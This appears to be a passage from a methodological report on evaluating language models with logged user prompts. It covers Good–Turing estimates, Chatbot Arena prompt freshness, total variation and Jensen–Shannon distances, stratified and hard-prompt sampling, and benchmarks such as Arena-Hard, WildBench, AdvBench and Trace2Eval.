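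Entropy describes only the kinds in the sample. To estimate how much traffic lies in kinds the sample missed, a tester can use the *Good–Turing estimate*:

unseen share ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

where *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once and *n* is the number of prompts in the sample. To see why this works, take one prompt out of the sample and check whether any of the others is of the same kind. For a kind that appears once, the answer is no. If 20% of the prompts have no match among the rest, then a new prompt from the same source has about a 20% chance of having no match either.

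Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a company's logs and sorts them by hand:

| Times each kind appears | Number of kinds | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 300 |
| 15 | 20 | 300 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 325 | 1,000 |

The entropy is 0.3 × ln(1/0.06) + 0.3 × ln(1/0.015) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.002) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.001), or about 4.73. The effective number of topics is therefore about 113, roughly a third of the 325 kinds on the list. The Good–Turing estimate is 200/1,000, so about 20% of the company's traffic consists of kinds that are missing from the sample, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

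Suppose software sorts the same prompts with a minimum cluster size of ten and perfectly recovers every kind large enough to qualify. It finds 25 clusters and leaves 400 prompts as outliers. Among the clustered prompts, the effective number of topics is 20 instead of 113. No cluster has only one member, so *N*₁ is zero and the Good–Turing formula gives an unseen share of zero. The true unseen share is still about 20%, but the minimum cluster size has removed the count needed to estimate it. The 600 Arena clusters have the same problem. Treating every outlier as a kind seen once would not help, because many outliers belong to common topics. K-means can't supply the count either, because the number of single-prompt clusters it produces depends mostly on how many clusters the researcher asked for.

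To get a usable *N*₁, a tester has to sort a random sample of prompts into kinds without setting a minimum size for a kind. People can do this for a thousand prompts, or a model can decide whether each new prompt matches a kind already on the list. Two people may still disagree about whether "restring a window blind" and "replace a blind's cord" are one kind or two, and every such decision changes the estimated unseen share.

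The estimate does not require frequencies to follow a power law. A tester needs an assumption like this only for further predictions, such as how many kinds of prompts make up the unseen share or how quickly that share would shrink in a much larger sample.

### How often people repeat a prompt

The most fine-grained measure is how many prompts resemble an earlier one. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measured this for prompts from 355,575 Chatbot Arena comparisons made between May and December 2024; Arena runs the site. It used the cosine similarity of the prompts' vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near zero when they are unrelated. The team counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7, a threshold it chose by reading examples. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day.

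This measures the unseen share almost directly, but it defines a kind of prompt very narrowly, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the prompts were on new topics. Requests for a poem about a cat and a poem about a tractor might fall below the threshold and count as different kinds, even though a model that can write one can probably write the other. Any other threshold would have given a different percentage.

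Arena reports that the share of fresh prompts settles at 70–80% and expects it to stay there in the long run. If the possible kinds of prompt never changed, the share would have to keep falling as past prompts accumulated, but the fall could be too slow to notice. Under a power law with *s* = 1.1 and infinitely many kinds of prompt, the share falls by only about 6% each time the collection doubles, for example from 75% to 70%. New subjects in the news also bring prompts that nobody could have sent before. Eight months of data is not enough to tell a true plateau from a slow decline.

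Variants of "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data, about twice the share of the largest cluster in the earlier topic analysis. Visitors also repeated questions known to trip up models, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The share of fresh prompts dropped in the week of 8 August, when an update to GPT-4o came out and people tested it with such questions. Many other duplicates came from one person sending the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day, which is probably much rarer on an ordinary chatbot than on a site for comparing models.

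### Heavy users

A small share of users also contribute a large share of conversations, which can distort the list of topics. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had contributed 243,000 conversations to Chatbot Arena, an average of 2.7 each, but some contributed far more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied an earlier Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. Only 115 of them had voted on at least 25 comparisons, and these users sent an average of 59 different queries each, or about 6,800 in total. If each query corresponds to roughly one conversation, fewer than 1% of the users produced about a fifth of the conversations.

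Their interests varied widely. One user's queries fell into four topics, mostly history and government, while another's covered more than 20. Part of this difference may come from volume, since the number of queries per person ranged from 25 to 380, and people who send more queries have more chances to change the subject. One person's 380 queries make up more than 1% of that dataset. If they all concerned one hobby, they would form a topic as prominent as poetry writing is in the 600-cluster analysis. A moderately active user with one strong interest could produce a cluster of 32 prompts.

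Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, report that a small number of IP addresses sent a disproportionate share of the conversations in the public WildChat log and skewed its topics, for example towards anime. They removed repeats from the same address before choosing their test prompts. In Claude conversations, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single subject. These came from a coordinated spam operation that used many accounts, so a limit on prompts per account would not have caught them.

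Heavy users also distort the Good–Turing estimate, which assumes that each prompt is an independent draw. If one person sends an unusual prompt three times, that kind of prompt no longer counts as seen once, so the estimated unseen share falls even though nobody else has become more likely to send it. Keeping one prompt per user avoids this, but the sample then describes what a typical user asks rather than what the system receives, which includes the 380 messages from one enthusiast. A tester can calculate both distributions, and a topic that is large among all prompts but tiny in the one-per-user sample probably depends on a few people.

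### Whether prompt topics follow a power law

Chiang and colleagues call the Arena distribution long-tailed but do not fit a curve to it. The cluster sizes they report allow a rough check. Under Zipf's law with *s* = 1, the largest of 600 clusters would hold 14% of the clustered prompts, or 7% of all prompts if half were outliers. It actually holds about 1%, so Zipf's law with *s* = 1 does not fit at this level of detail. A flatter power law fits better. With *s* = 0.5 and the largest cluster at 1.1%, the fifth-largest would hold 0.49% and all 600 together would hold 52%. This is compatible with the published sizes if nearly half of the prompts were outliers, but so are many curves that are not power laws.

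A proper test would need the size of every cluster. The analyst would fit a power law and at least one alternative, such as the lognormal distribution (in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve), and compare how well each predicts held-out data. The analyst would also have to repeat the test with coarser and finer clusters, because the minimum cluster size excludes the smallest clusters and the settings affect the rest of the distribution. If *s* changed a great deal between these tests, it would reflect the pipeline more than the users' prompts.

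The loose claim, that many rare kinds together make up much of the traffic, is well supported when kinds are defined finely. The strict claim is unproven for the Arena prompts, and an exponent as low as 0.5 would make it less useful even if it were true. When *s* is 1 or less, the shares can add up to 100% only if the list of kinds is finite. The amount of traffic beyond the sample then depends on where the list ends, which cannot be estimated from 600 clusters with the smallest kinds removed.

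## How curated benchmarks differ from logged use

A curated benchmark can differ from real use in the topics it leaves out, the proportions of the topics it includes, and the form of its prompts. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on 500 questions that staff wrote from the product brochures. The test might have no questions about lost cards, and mortgages might make up 40% of it but 5% of customers' messages. Staff might also write "What documents must I provide to open a joint account?" where customers type "joint acct what do i need". Form includes length, vagueness and missing context, as when a customer mentions a letter that the chatbot can't see.

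These mismatches need different fixes. Weighting can correct wrong proportions, but it can't add a missing topic, just as it can't fill gaps in a log. Wrong form is the easiest mismatch to overlook because a table of topics doesn't show it. The usual fix is to collect real users' wording.

### Two distance measures

Researchers often summarise a mismatch in topics as a single number. The simplest is the *total variation distance*. If topic *i* has share *p*ᵢ in the benchmark and *q*ᵢ in the log, it is

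TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

TV is the share of the benchmark that would have to move to other topics for it to match the log. It runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no topics in common). If a model's failure rate on each topic is the same in both sets, the difference in topic mix can change its overall failure rate by at most TV.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how well a prompt's topic gives away its origin. Imagine mixing equal numbers of prompts from the benchmark and the log, drawing one, and revealing only its topic. The divergence is the average amount of information the topic provides about which set the prompt came from. It is 0 bits if the topic is no clue at all and 1 bit if it always settles the question. The formula is

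JS = *H*(*m*) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

where *m* is the average of the two distributions and *H* is the entropy, this time with logarithms to base 2.

For example, suppose a benchmark is 50% billing questions and 50% technical questions, while the log is 50% billing, 25% technical and 25% complaints. The total variation distance between them is 0.25, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.16 bits.

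Both measures depend on the list of topics. Merging topics can lower them but never raise them, so a coarse list can hide a large mismatch. Two samples from the same source will also usually score slightly above zero by chance. If the categories are topics, neither measure detects differences in how prompts are written, so a set of polished prompts and a set of half-finished questions with the same mix of topics would have a distance of zero.

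### Synthetic and authentic questions at a university

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found all three mismatches in one small system. They studied a chatbot at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology that answers students' questions using material it retrieves from official web pages and documents. Developers commonly test such systems on *synthetic* questions, which a language model writes from the documents. Google's NotebookLM, on its default settings, produced 1,851 synthetic questions for the study. The researchers also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know and got 322 distinct questions from 89 people. They call these questions authentic, although they come from a survey and not from logs.

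| | Synthetic | Authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Academic calendar | None | 7.5% |
| Internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Three largest categories | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Different source pages or documents | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the most-used source | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Questions with no single source | None | 49% |

The source figures for students cover only the 165 questions that an annotator could match to one page or document. A quarter of those matched the academic calendar. The 157 questions left out needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match.

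This synthetic set misrepresented common questions as well as rare ones. The generator spread its questions across the documents, so a page that hundreds of students might consult every week got few more questions than one that hardly anybody reads. This made the distribution flatter than the real one, with too few questions about schedules and too many about internships and theses.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of categories was 0.203 bits. Kucia and Gawlik don't give the total variation distance, but it is at least 0.26 based on class schedules and the academic calendar alone, and below about 0.52 by a standard inequality between the two measures. In the worst case, the wrong mix of topics could shift an overall failure rate by at least 26 percentage points.

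Generating more questions would not have fixed this. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 synthetic questions and compared each with the full set of 1,851. The average divergence was only 0.016 bits, and the subsets covered 93% of the full set's categories, so 165 questions were enough to nearly reach the final mix of topics. Further questions covered more documents but hardly any new kinds of request. A larger sample gets closer to the distribution it comes from, which here was the generator's. A developer could instruct a generator to write more questions about schedules, but would first need to know that students ask about them. Even 100 real questions would probably reveal a gap as large as the one between 8% and 27%.

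The mismatch also changed the results. The researchers measured how often three search configurations returned the right source in their top five results. The rate was 82–90% on synthetic questions but only 53–55% on student questions. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for category and appeared in six of the seven largest categories the sets shared, so the synthetic set's wrong category proportions can't explain all of it. The students' short wording probably explains much of the rest.

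The configuration with keyword matching scored highest on the synthetic questions, at 89.6%, compared with 84.9% for the same software without it. On student questions, it scored 52.7% with keyword matching and 54.5% without. Kucia and Gawlik present this reversal as evidence that a synthetic test can select the wrong system, but the difference on student questions is only three questions out of 165. It is safer to conclude that keyword matching gave students no detectable benefit, while it raised the average search time from 1.57 to 2.70 seconds.

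Realistic questions can be a poor test too. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular sources would have scored 54.5% on the student set, as high as the best real configuration. That score is slightly inflated because the same questions determined which sources were most popular. On the synthetic set, the system would have scored only 23.3%.

These results come from a few dozen students in one faculty, who may have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Logged prompts can be long. In their collection of conversations with search-equipped models, Miroyan and colleagues found an average of 16.3 words for factual lookups but 85.1 for requests to process a text, which often include the text itself. A benchmark of one-sentence questions would therefore have longer prompts than the Warsaw students wrote, but much shorter ones than a user would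 send when pasting in a contract.

### What people want from an answer

Prompts on the same topic can also ask for very different things. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions from real users with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from graduate-level textbooks. The users' questions came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French climate chatbot. A language model labelled each question's topic, the user's purpose and the kind of answer the question called for.

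Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of users' questions. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered. About 60% of the benchmark's questions were fact lookups, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or a piece of writing. The benchmark called for single values, brief statements and multiple-choice answers, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists.

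The researchers then repeated the comparison using only questions about atmospheric science. The differences in purpose and form remained, so correcting the topic shares would not make ClimaQA resemble real use. This mismatch is expected of a graduate science test, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses the score as evidence that a chatbot handles the public's climate questions well.

### Harmful-request benchmarks against ordinary chat

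Safety benchmarks differ from logged use on purpose. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared them with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company.

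Kaur turned every prompt into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. With a neural embedding model, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the logged prompts. A simpler method based on word counts gave 0.18 and 0.057. The difference is more than threefold with both methods, and Kaur treats it as evidence that the benchmarks do not represent deployment.

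That conclusion is surely right, but the ratio adds little support for it. Prompts in a narrow set are always more similar to one another than to prompts in a log that covers many topics. Four hundred real requests for cake recipes from LMSYS-Chat-1M would show the same pattern. Interpreting the 0.055 requires knowing how similar the logged prompts are to one another, which Kaur does not report.

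The nearest substitute is a diversity score for WildChat in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025), which implies an average similarity of about 0.07 between pairs of prompts. The comparison is rough because the log and the embedding model are different. If the LMSYS figure is close to this, logged prompts are almost as similar to benchmark prompts as they are to each other.

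On these borrowed figures, the benchmarks' narrowness could explain about four-fifths of the squared distance between their average vector and the log's. The squared distance between the average vectors of two sets is approximately the similarity within one, plus the similarity within the other, minus twice the similarity between them. For the benchmarks and the log, that is 0.19 + 0.07 − 2 × 0.055, or 0.15. If the log were divided into topics as narrow as the benchmarks, the average similarity between a topic and the whole log would be 0.07. The typical squared distance between real prompts on one topic and the whole log would then be 0.19 + 0.07 − 2 × 0.07, or 0.12.

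Kaur also reports that, on other distance measures, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other (0.014–0.022) as from the log (0.014–0.020). Kaur takes this to mean that the two benchmarks cover a narrow region of possible attacks and, even together, don't show where real use lies. But if two collections of harmful requests are that far apart, a similar distance from everyday chat is weak evidence that either is unrealistic.

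The more important question is whether the benchmarks resemble what people send when they do want something harmful. Kaur concedes that the comparison can't answer this, since LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use, and says that no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Kaur could have partly checked by separately comparing the benchmarks with the conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged, which were about 5% of the total, or roughly 450 in a random sample of this size.

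Kaur's better argument does not rely on distances. If a model produces no harmful responses on a benchmark, we can put an upper limit on its failure rate for similar prompts, but not on its failure rate in deployment unless there is some reason to think the two are connected. A model could refuse all 520 AdvBench requests and still give dangerous advice to every user who asks about mixing medicines.

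### Gaps within a single skill

A benchmark can lack questions on a topic that its name suggests it covers. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for searching 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. The user types a purpose, such as "writing a function in Go", and a language model writes three example test questions for it. The tool then finds the benchmark items whose vectors are most similar to those of the examples, and another model removes items that are clearly off topic.

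A grader judged 87% of the results relevant for functions in Python, 74% for C++, 48% for Rust, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. The rates varied less for story requests, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. A developer who picks a model for its programming score may therefore be relying mostly on evidence about Python.

These percentages describe only what benchmarks cover. A benchmark with little Go could have the right proportions if few users ask for Go. But Java is one of the most widely used languages, so its position below Rust suggests that benchmark items don't follow demand. The grader was a language model whose average verdicts were close to those of human judges for most groups of queries, but it agreed with them only weakly to moderately on which individual queries had the best results.

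Diddee and colleagues found that the form of a question can change which model looks best. They ranked eight models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu mythology and again on items about Hinduism from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose how a passage continues. Some of the top models on the first test ranked near the bottom on the second. A buyer who knew only that both tests were about Hinduism could not tell which ranking would hold for customers' questions.

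### Security questions from real users

Logged prompts can reveal requests that experts would not think to test. Earlier studies of how well models advise people on digital security tested them on common misconceptions and frequently asked questions that experts had written. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for real users' prompts on these topics in a later, larger release of WildChat with 3.2 million conversations. They kept unique English prompts, removed very long ones and known jailbreak openings, and used language models to classify the remaining 1.7 million. The models classified 14,727 prompts, or 0.9%, as being about security or privacy.

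The researchers read 50 prompts from each of nine categories to see what people wanted. In a third of the prompts, users asked for general knowledge, including answers to exam questions. In others, they asked the model to write an appeal to Google to restore an account, string along a scammer by email, or reveal its own access key. Few of these requests would appear on an expert's list of frequently asked questions. Because the researchers sampled each category equally, the percentages don't show how common each request is in WildChat.

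Kim and colleagues then put 270 requests for advice to five models, ten times each. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the prompts, while Llama 4 Scout did so on 47%. But the researchers didn't run the same models on the older expert-written questions, so we can't tell from the study how misleading those questions would have been.

Only 10 of the 171 security prompts (6%) that the researchers examined with their surrounding conversations depended on what came before, so missing context was a small problem. This figure isn't comparable to the 49% of Warsaw questions without a single source, because a question such as "When does my exam start?" can make sense on its own and still have no answer in a fixed set of web pages.

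### The case for curation

Answers to logged prompts are hard to grade, whereas a few lines of code can grade a maths benchmark by comparing each answer with the correct number. Liu, Xie and Jiang note that users' questions are often open-ended and depend on context, so reference answers are hard to collect in large numbers. To grade just 270 prompts, Kim and colleagues had two models write 540 checklists of what a good answer should include, and two researchers reviewed every checklist. They also averaged the scores of three grading models, because two of the models gave their own answers the highest scores.

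Curated prompts can also be harder, which makes differences between models easier to detect. If one model fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and another on 1%, a tester needs roughly 2,300 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If a harder set raised the failure rates to 40% and 20%, about 80 prompts per model would be enough. Logs contain difficult prompts too, but somebody has to find them. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* used a language model to rate the difficulty of several training datasets, and it generally rated the synthetic prompts harder than the human-written ones. Using fewer, harder prompts is worthwhile only if the models rank the same way on them as on ordinary prompts, and the Hinduism example shows that a tester can't assume they will.

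Researchers can also write prompts to isolate one behaviour. To test whether models give varied answers, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that each had many good answers. They added 1,000 prompts from WildChat, which gave them both a controlled test and a more natural one.

Coverage is another reason to depart from real proportions. The synthetic questions in Warsaw drew on at least 112 sources that no student question matched. If the search software had failed to index one of them, the student questions would not have exposed the fault. Kucia and Gawlik therefore recommend using both kinds of question, and object only to treating the synthetic ones as a sample of future traffic.

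Random sampling can't supply enough very rare and dangerous requests. If they occur once per million messages, collecting as many prompts as HarmBench contains would take about 400 million messages, whereas a few people can write that many in a few weeks. These benchmarks are designed to test rare requests rather than reproduce normal use, much as engineers test a bridge with a load it may never carry. Their results show whether a model refuses the requests their designers thought of, in the wording the designers chose, but not how often harm will occur in use.

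## How to build an evaluation set from logs

Since different questions call for different samples, testers have to decide what number they want to estimate before they draw any prompts from a log. The raw average score means something different under each of these designs:

| Design | What the raw average score estimates | Weights needed for the traffic average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | Average over the logged traffic | None |
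| Proportional strata | The same, with slightly less chance variation | None |
| Equal numbers per topic | Average over topics, whatever their size | Each topic's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample |
| Hard prompts only | Average over the prompts that pass the filter | No weights are enough without a sample of the easy prompts |

### A uniform sample of 500 prompts

In a uniform sample, every prompt in the log has the same chance of selection, so common topics make up most of the sample. A topic with 1% of the traffic appears about five times in a sample of 500 prompts. If the model answers half of the requests on that topic acceptably, the standard error of its score there is about 22 percentage points, which makes the score nearly useless.

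In a random sample of 500 prompts, a topic with 0.1% of the traffic has an expected count of 0.5. The probability that the topic doesn't appear in the sample is (1 − 0.001)^500, or 0.61, and the probability that it appears exactly once is 0.30.

Proportional sampling reduces chance variation in the sample. The tester first divides the traffic into predefined groups called *strata*, such as topics, then draws prompts from each in proportion to its share of the traffic. A topic with 1% of the traffic therefore contributes exactly five of the 500 prompts. The raw average still estimates the traffic average, but five prompts are too few to judge the topic.

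### Equal numbers per topic

Equal allocation gives every topic the same number of prompts. Suppose a bank's traffic falls into five topics, and the bank can afford to grade 500 answers. In this invented example, the standard errors are in percentage points:

| Topic | Share of traffic | True rate of acceptable answers | Proportional sample (standard error) | Equal sample (standard error) | Weight in the equal sample |
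|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 50% | 96% | 250 prompts (1.2) | 100 prompts (2.0) | 2.5 |
| Cards | 30% | 92% | 150 prompts (2.2) | 100 prompts (2.7) | 1.5 |
| Loans | 15% | 85% | 75 prompts (4.1) | 100 prompts (3.6) | 0.75 |
| Tax | 4% | 70% | 20 prompts (10.2) | 100 prompts (4.6) | 0.2 |
| Pension transfers | 1% | 50% | 5 prompts (22.4) | 100 prompts (5.0) | 0.05 |

The equal sample gives a usable score for every topic, but its raw average would be about 78.6%, while customers get acceptable answers about 91.7% of the time. The raw average is too low because pension transfers make up 20% of the sample but only 1% of the traffic.

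The weighted estimate corrects this:

traffic average ≈ Σ *W*ₕ × *ȳ*ₕ

where *W*ₕ is the share of traffic in stratum *h* and *ȳ*ₕ is the average score on the prompts sampled from it. With the true rates, this gives 0.50 × 96 + 0.30 × 92 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 50, or about 91.7%. Multiplying each prompt's score by its sampling weight and dividing the total by 500 gives the same result.

Leaving out the weights can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model scores 94%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 70% on the five topics. It beats the first model on the raw average of the equal sample, 83.8% to 78.6%, but would do one point worse on the bank's actual traffic.

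Weighting usually makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the weighted estimate is the square root of Σ *W*ₕ²*s*ₕ²/*n*ₕ, where *s*ₕ² is the variance of scores within the stratum and *n*ₕ is the number of prompts drawn from it. In the example, it is 1.4 points for the equal sample and 1.2 for the proportional one. If the bank instead takes 50 prompts each for tax and pension transfers and splits the other 400 among the larger topics in proportion to their traffic, the overall error stays at about 1.2 points, as in the proportional sample, but the error for pension transfers falls from 22 points to 7. For most purposes, the best starting point is probably to set a minimum number of prompts per topic and sample the rest in proportion to traffic.

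The bank needs the traffic shares, which it can estimate cheaply by having a model label, say, 50,000 logged prompts without answering them. Even if some labels are wrong, the weighted average is still sound as long as the bank uses the same labels for the shares and the sampling. But the score for loans then describes prompts labelled as loans, some of which may be about cards.

The strata also have to cover all the traffic. Prompts that clustering leaves without a topic can form their own stratum. The tester can pool the thousands of topics that are too small to sample separately into another stratum and draw from it at random.

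### Selecting hard prompts

Some builders keep only hard prompts because these separate models more efficiently, but weighting cannot then recover a model's success rate on all traffic. Suppose 20% of traffic passes a difficulty filter and a model answers 70% of those prompts acceptably. Its rate on all traffic could be anywhere from 14% to 94%, because the set contains no information about the other 80%. A modest sample of the discarded prompts would be enough to estimate it. If the model answers 95% of that sample acceptably, its estimated overall rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95%, or 90%.

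Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, describe a filter with seven criteria. A hard prompt should:

- ask for a specific output
- need knowledge of a particular field
- have several parts or levels of reasoning
- involve problem-solving
- call for creativity
- require technical accuracy
- relate to a real-world use.

Meta's Llama 3 70B checked more than a million Arena prompts against the list of criteria. The question "what is cake" met one criterion, while a request for a precise home-made nutrient solution for hydroponic lettuce met six. The roughly 20% of prompts that met six or more became the "Hard Prompts" category, which had its own ranking based on visitors' votes. This ranking differed noticeably from the overall one. The small Llama 3 8B was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall, but fell well behind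 it on the hard ones.

The criteria describe the request, not how often models fail on it. A textbook integral also met six of them, though a recent model could probably solve it. Some criteria exclude few prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 75,000 Arena prompts and marked 88% as having a real-world application, but only 26% as requiring creativity. It labelled 17.9% as meeting at least six criteria and 0.2% as meeting all seven.

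The difficulty of the prompts can affect which model wins. *What's up with Llama 3?*, by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, examined 1,000 comparisons between Llama 3 70B and three leading rivals. Llama 3's win rate fell by roughly ten points or more as prompts met more of the difficulty criteria. It did best on open-ended writing and worst on technical tasks such as maths. A ranking based on hard prompts is therefore useful to a buyer whose work is hard in the same way, but it could mislead a firm that mostly wants help with writing.

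### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard-Auto, which Li, Chiang and colleagues built in 2024, combined a difficulty filter with equal allocation. They started with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and anything not in English, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topic clusters. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt against the seven criteria, and the team discarded prompts that met fewer than six and clusters whose prompts met fewer than five on average. From the more than 500 clusters that remained, the team picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

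Two prompts are too few to measure performance on a cluster, so equal allocation only added variety here. The raw score gives every selected cluster equal weight, regardless of its share of traffic. It measures how often a grader prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model on hard English prompts, mostly technical ones. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) put coding and debugging at more than 57% of Arena-Hard, far above programming's share of ChatGPT messages. Li and colleagues concede that their criteria may favour technical subjects. A later version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*.

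For ranking models, the selection worked much better than random sampling. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with two random sets of 500 Arena prompts, using 20 models and Arena visitors' votes as the reference:

| Measure | Arena-Hard | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models with confidence intervals that do not overlap | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Rank correlation with visitors' votes | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

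The same exercise with WildChat gave a rank correlation of 0.92 for the filtered set and 0.46 for a random set of 250 prompts.

This result is surprising because visitors vote on easy prompts as well as hard ones, so a uniform sample of Arena prompts should come closer to the reference than a filtered one. Chance is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the random sets separated nearly as many pairs of models with confidence but ranked them differently from the voters. More likely, the automatic grader judged answers to easy prompts differently from visitors. If so, the result is a reason for caution about automatic graders and does not show that uniform samples are unsuitable for estimating averages.

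The method is also cheap. Li and colleagues estimate that labelling 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with Llama 3 70B. By comparison, they cite a cost of more than $120,000 for the 500 expert-written questions in GPQA, a science benchmark.

### WildBench

WildBench takes a different approach, keeping the mix of task types but removing easy tasks. Lin and colleagues began with a million WildChat conversations and applied a series of filters:

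1. They removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000 (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. They removed conversations with more than five turns, those not in English and those with toxic content.
3. They discarded requests whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another request.
4. They kept only the last conversation from each device.
5. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task, and the team dropped tasks that all three called easy or very easy.
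6. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, keeping the mix of categories close to that of the original data.
7. People reviewed the tasks and removed nonsensical ones, leaving 1,024.

Lin and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as natural. That is fair for the 12 broad categories, but the harder tasks in each category now represent the whole category. If most factual questions in WildChat are easy, the few difficult ones left after filtering make up the entire share for factual questions. The average request in WildBench is 979 characters long, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark of simpler instructions. A WildBench score therefore measures performance on fairly demanding English requests with roughly WildChat's mix of categories. It doesn't measure how often the model satisfies WildChat's users, and it is unsuitable for estimating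 harm because WildBench excludes toxic conversations.

WildBench and Arena-Hard rank models similarly despite covering different topics. Across 14 models, the rank correlation with Arena's hard English ranking was 0.965 for Arena-Hard and 0.943–0.978 for WildBench's two main scoring methods. But the mix of tasks can matter when comparing particular pairs of models. On AlpacaEval, where more than half of the tasks ask for information, a tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 44.7%, compared with 34.4% for the much larger Llama 3 70B. On WildBench, the larger model did better overall, although the two were about equal on information-seeking and creative tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to both AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its weaker grading instructions.

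### Matching a distribution: Trace2Eval

Sometimes an evaluation set has to be small because each task takes a lot of work to prepare. This is the case for coding agents, which edit a user's files and run commands. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from traces, which are records of what users asked and what the agent did. They collected 20,000 traces from June and July 2026 and identified 14,603 as about code.

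Shi and colleagues drew about the same number of traces each day. This equal allocation by date over-represents quiet days. If a service had 10,000 sessions on each weekday and 4,000 on each weekend day, the weekend would hold 14% of the traffic but 29% of such a sample. Weighting each trace by its day's volume would correct this, but they took the sample's own proportions as their target.

They then labelled every coding trace on six axes with a total of 171 categories. Two axes describe the type of task, two the technical field, one the setting and one the user's role. For each category, the target was its share of the coding traces times 300, rounded to a whole number. A *greedy* algorithm, which makes the best choice available at each step, filled these quotas. It gave each unselected trace a score equal to

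Σ max(*t* − *c*, 0) / max(*t*, 1)

where the sum runs over the trace's six labels, *t* is the target for a label and *c* is the number of traces already selected with it. If the target for web development was 60 and the set had 15 such traces, that label would add 0.75. The algorithm selected the trace with the highest score, updated the counts and repeated until it had 300.

Shi and colleagues compared these 300 candidates with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in existing software projects. The table gives each set's total variation distance from the coding traces, where 0 means an identical mix.

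| Axis | SWE-bench, three versions combined | Trace2Eval candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task, broad | 0.724 | 0.012 |
| Type of task, fine | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Setting | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Technical field, broad | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Technical field, fine | 0.532 | 0.023 |
| User's role | 0.249 | 0.006 |

The largest differences come from SWE-bench's focus on bug fixing, which makes up 67.4% of its tasks but only 13.8% of the coding traces that received a task type. Software developers account for 81.5% of the users implied by SWE-bench tasks and 68.0% of those behind the traces.

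The calculation behind the broad distance of 0.72 between SWE-bench and the coding traces appears to count "unassigned" as a category, which would overstate the difference in content. About 48% of the traces received no task type, often because a request mixed several aims. Programming makes up 53.1% of the traces with a task type and all of SWE-bench, so the distance without the unassigned traces is about 0.47, which is still very large.

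The algorithm chose traces to match these shares, so the candidates' small distances are expected. On an axis with 20 equally common categories, a random draw of 300 traces would typically have a distance of about 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the candidates and 0.5 to 0.8 for SWE-bench on the finer axes. Most of the improvement over SWE-bench therefore comes from using real requests.

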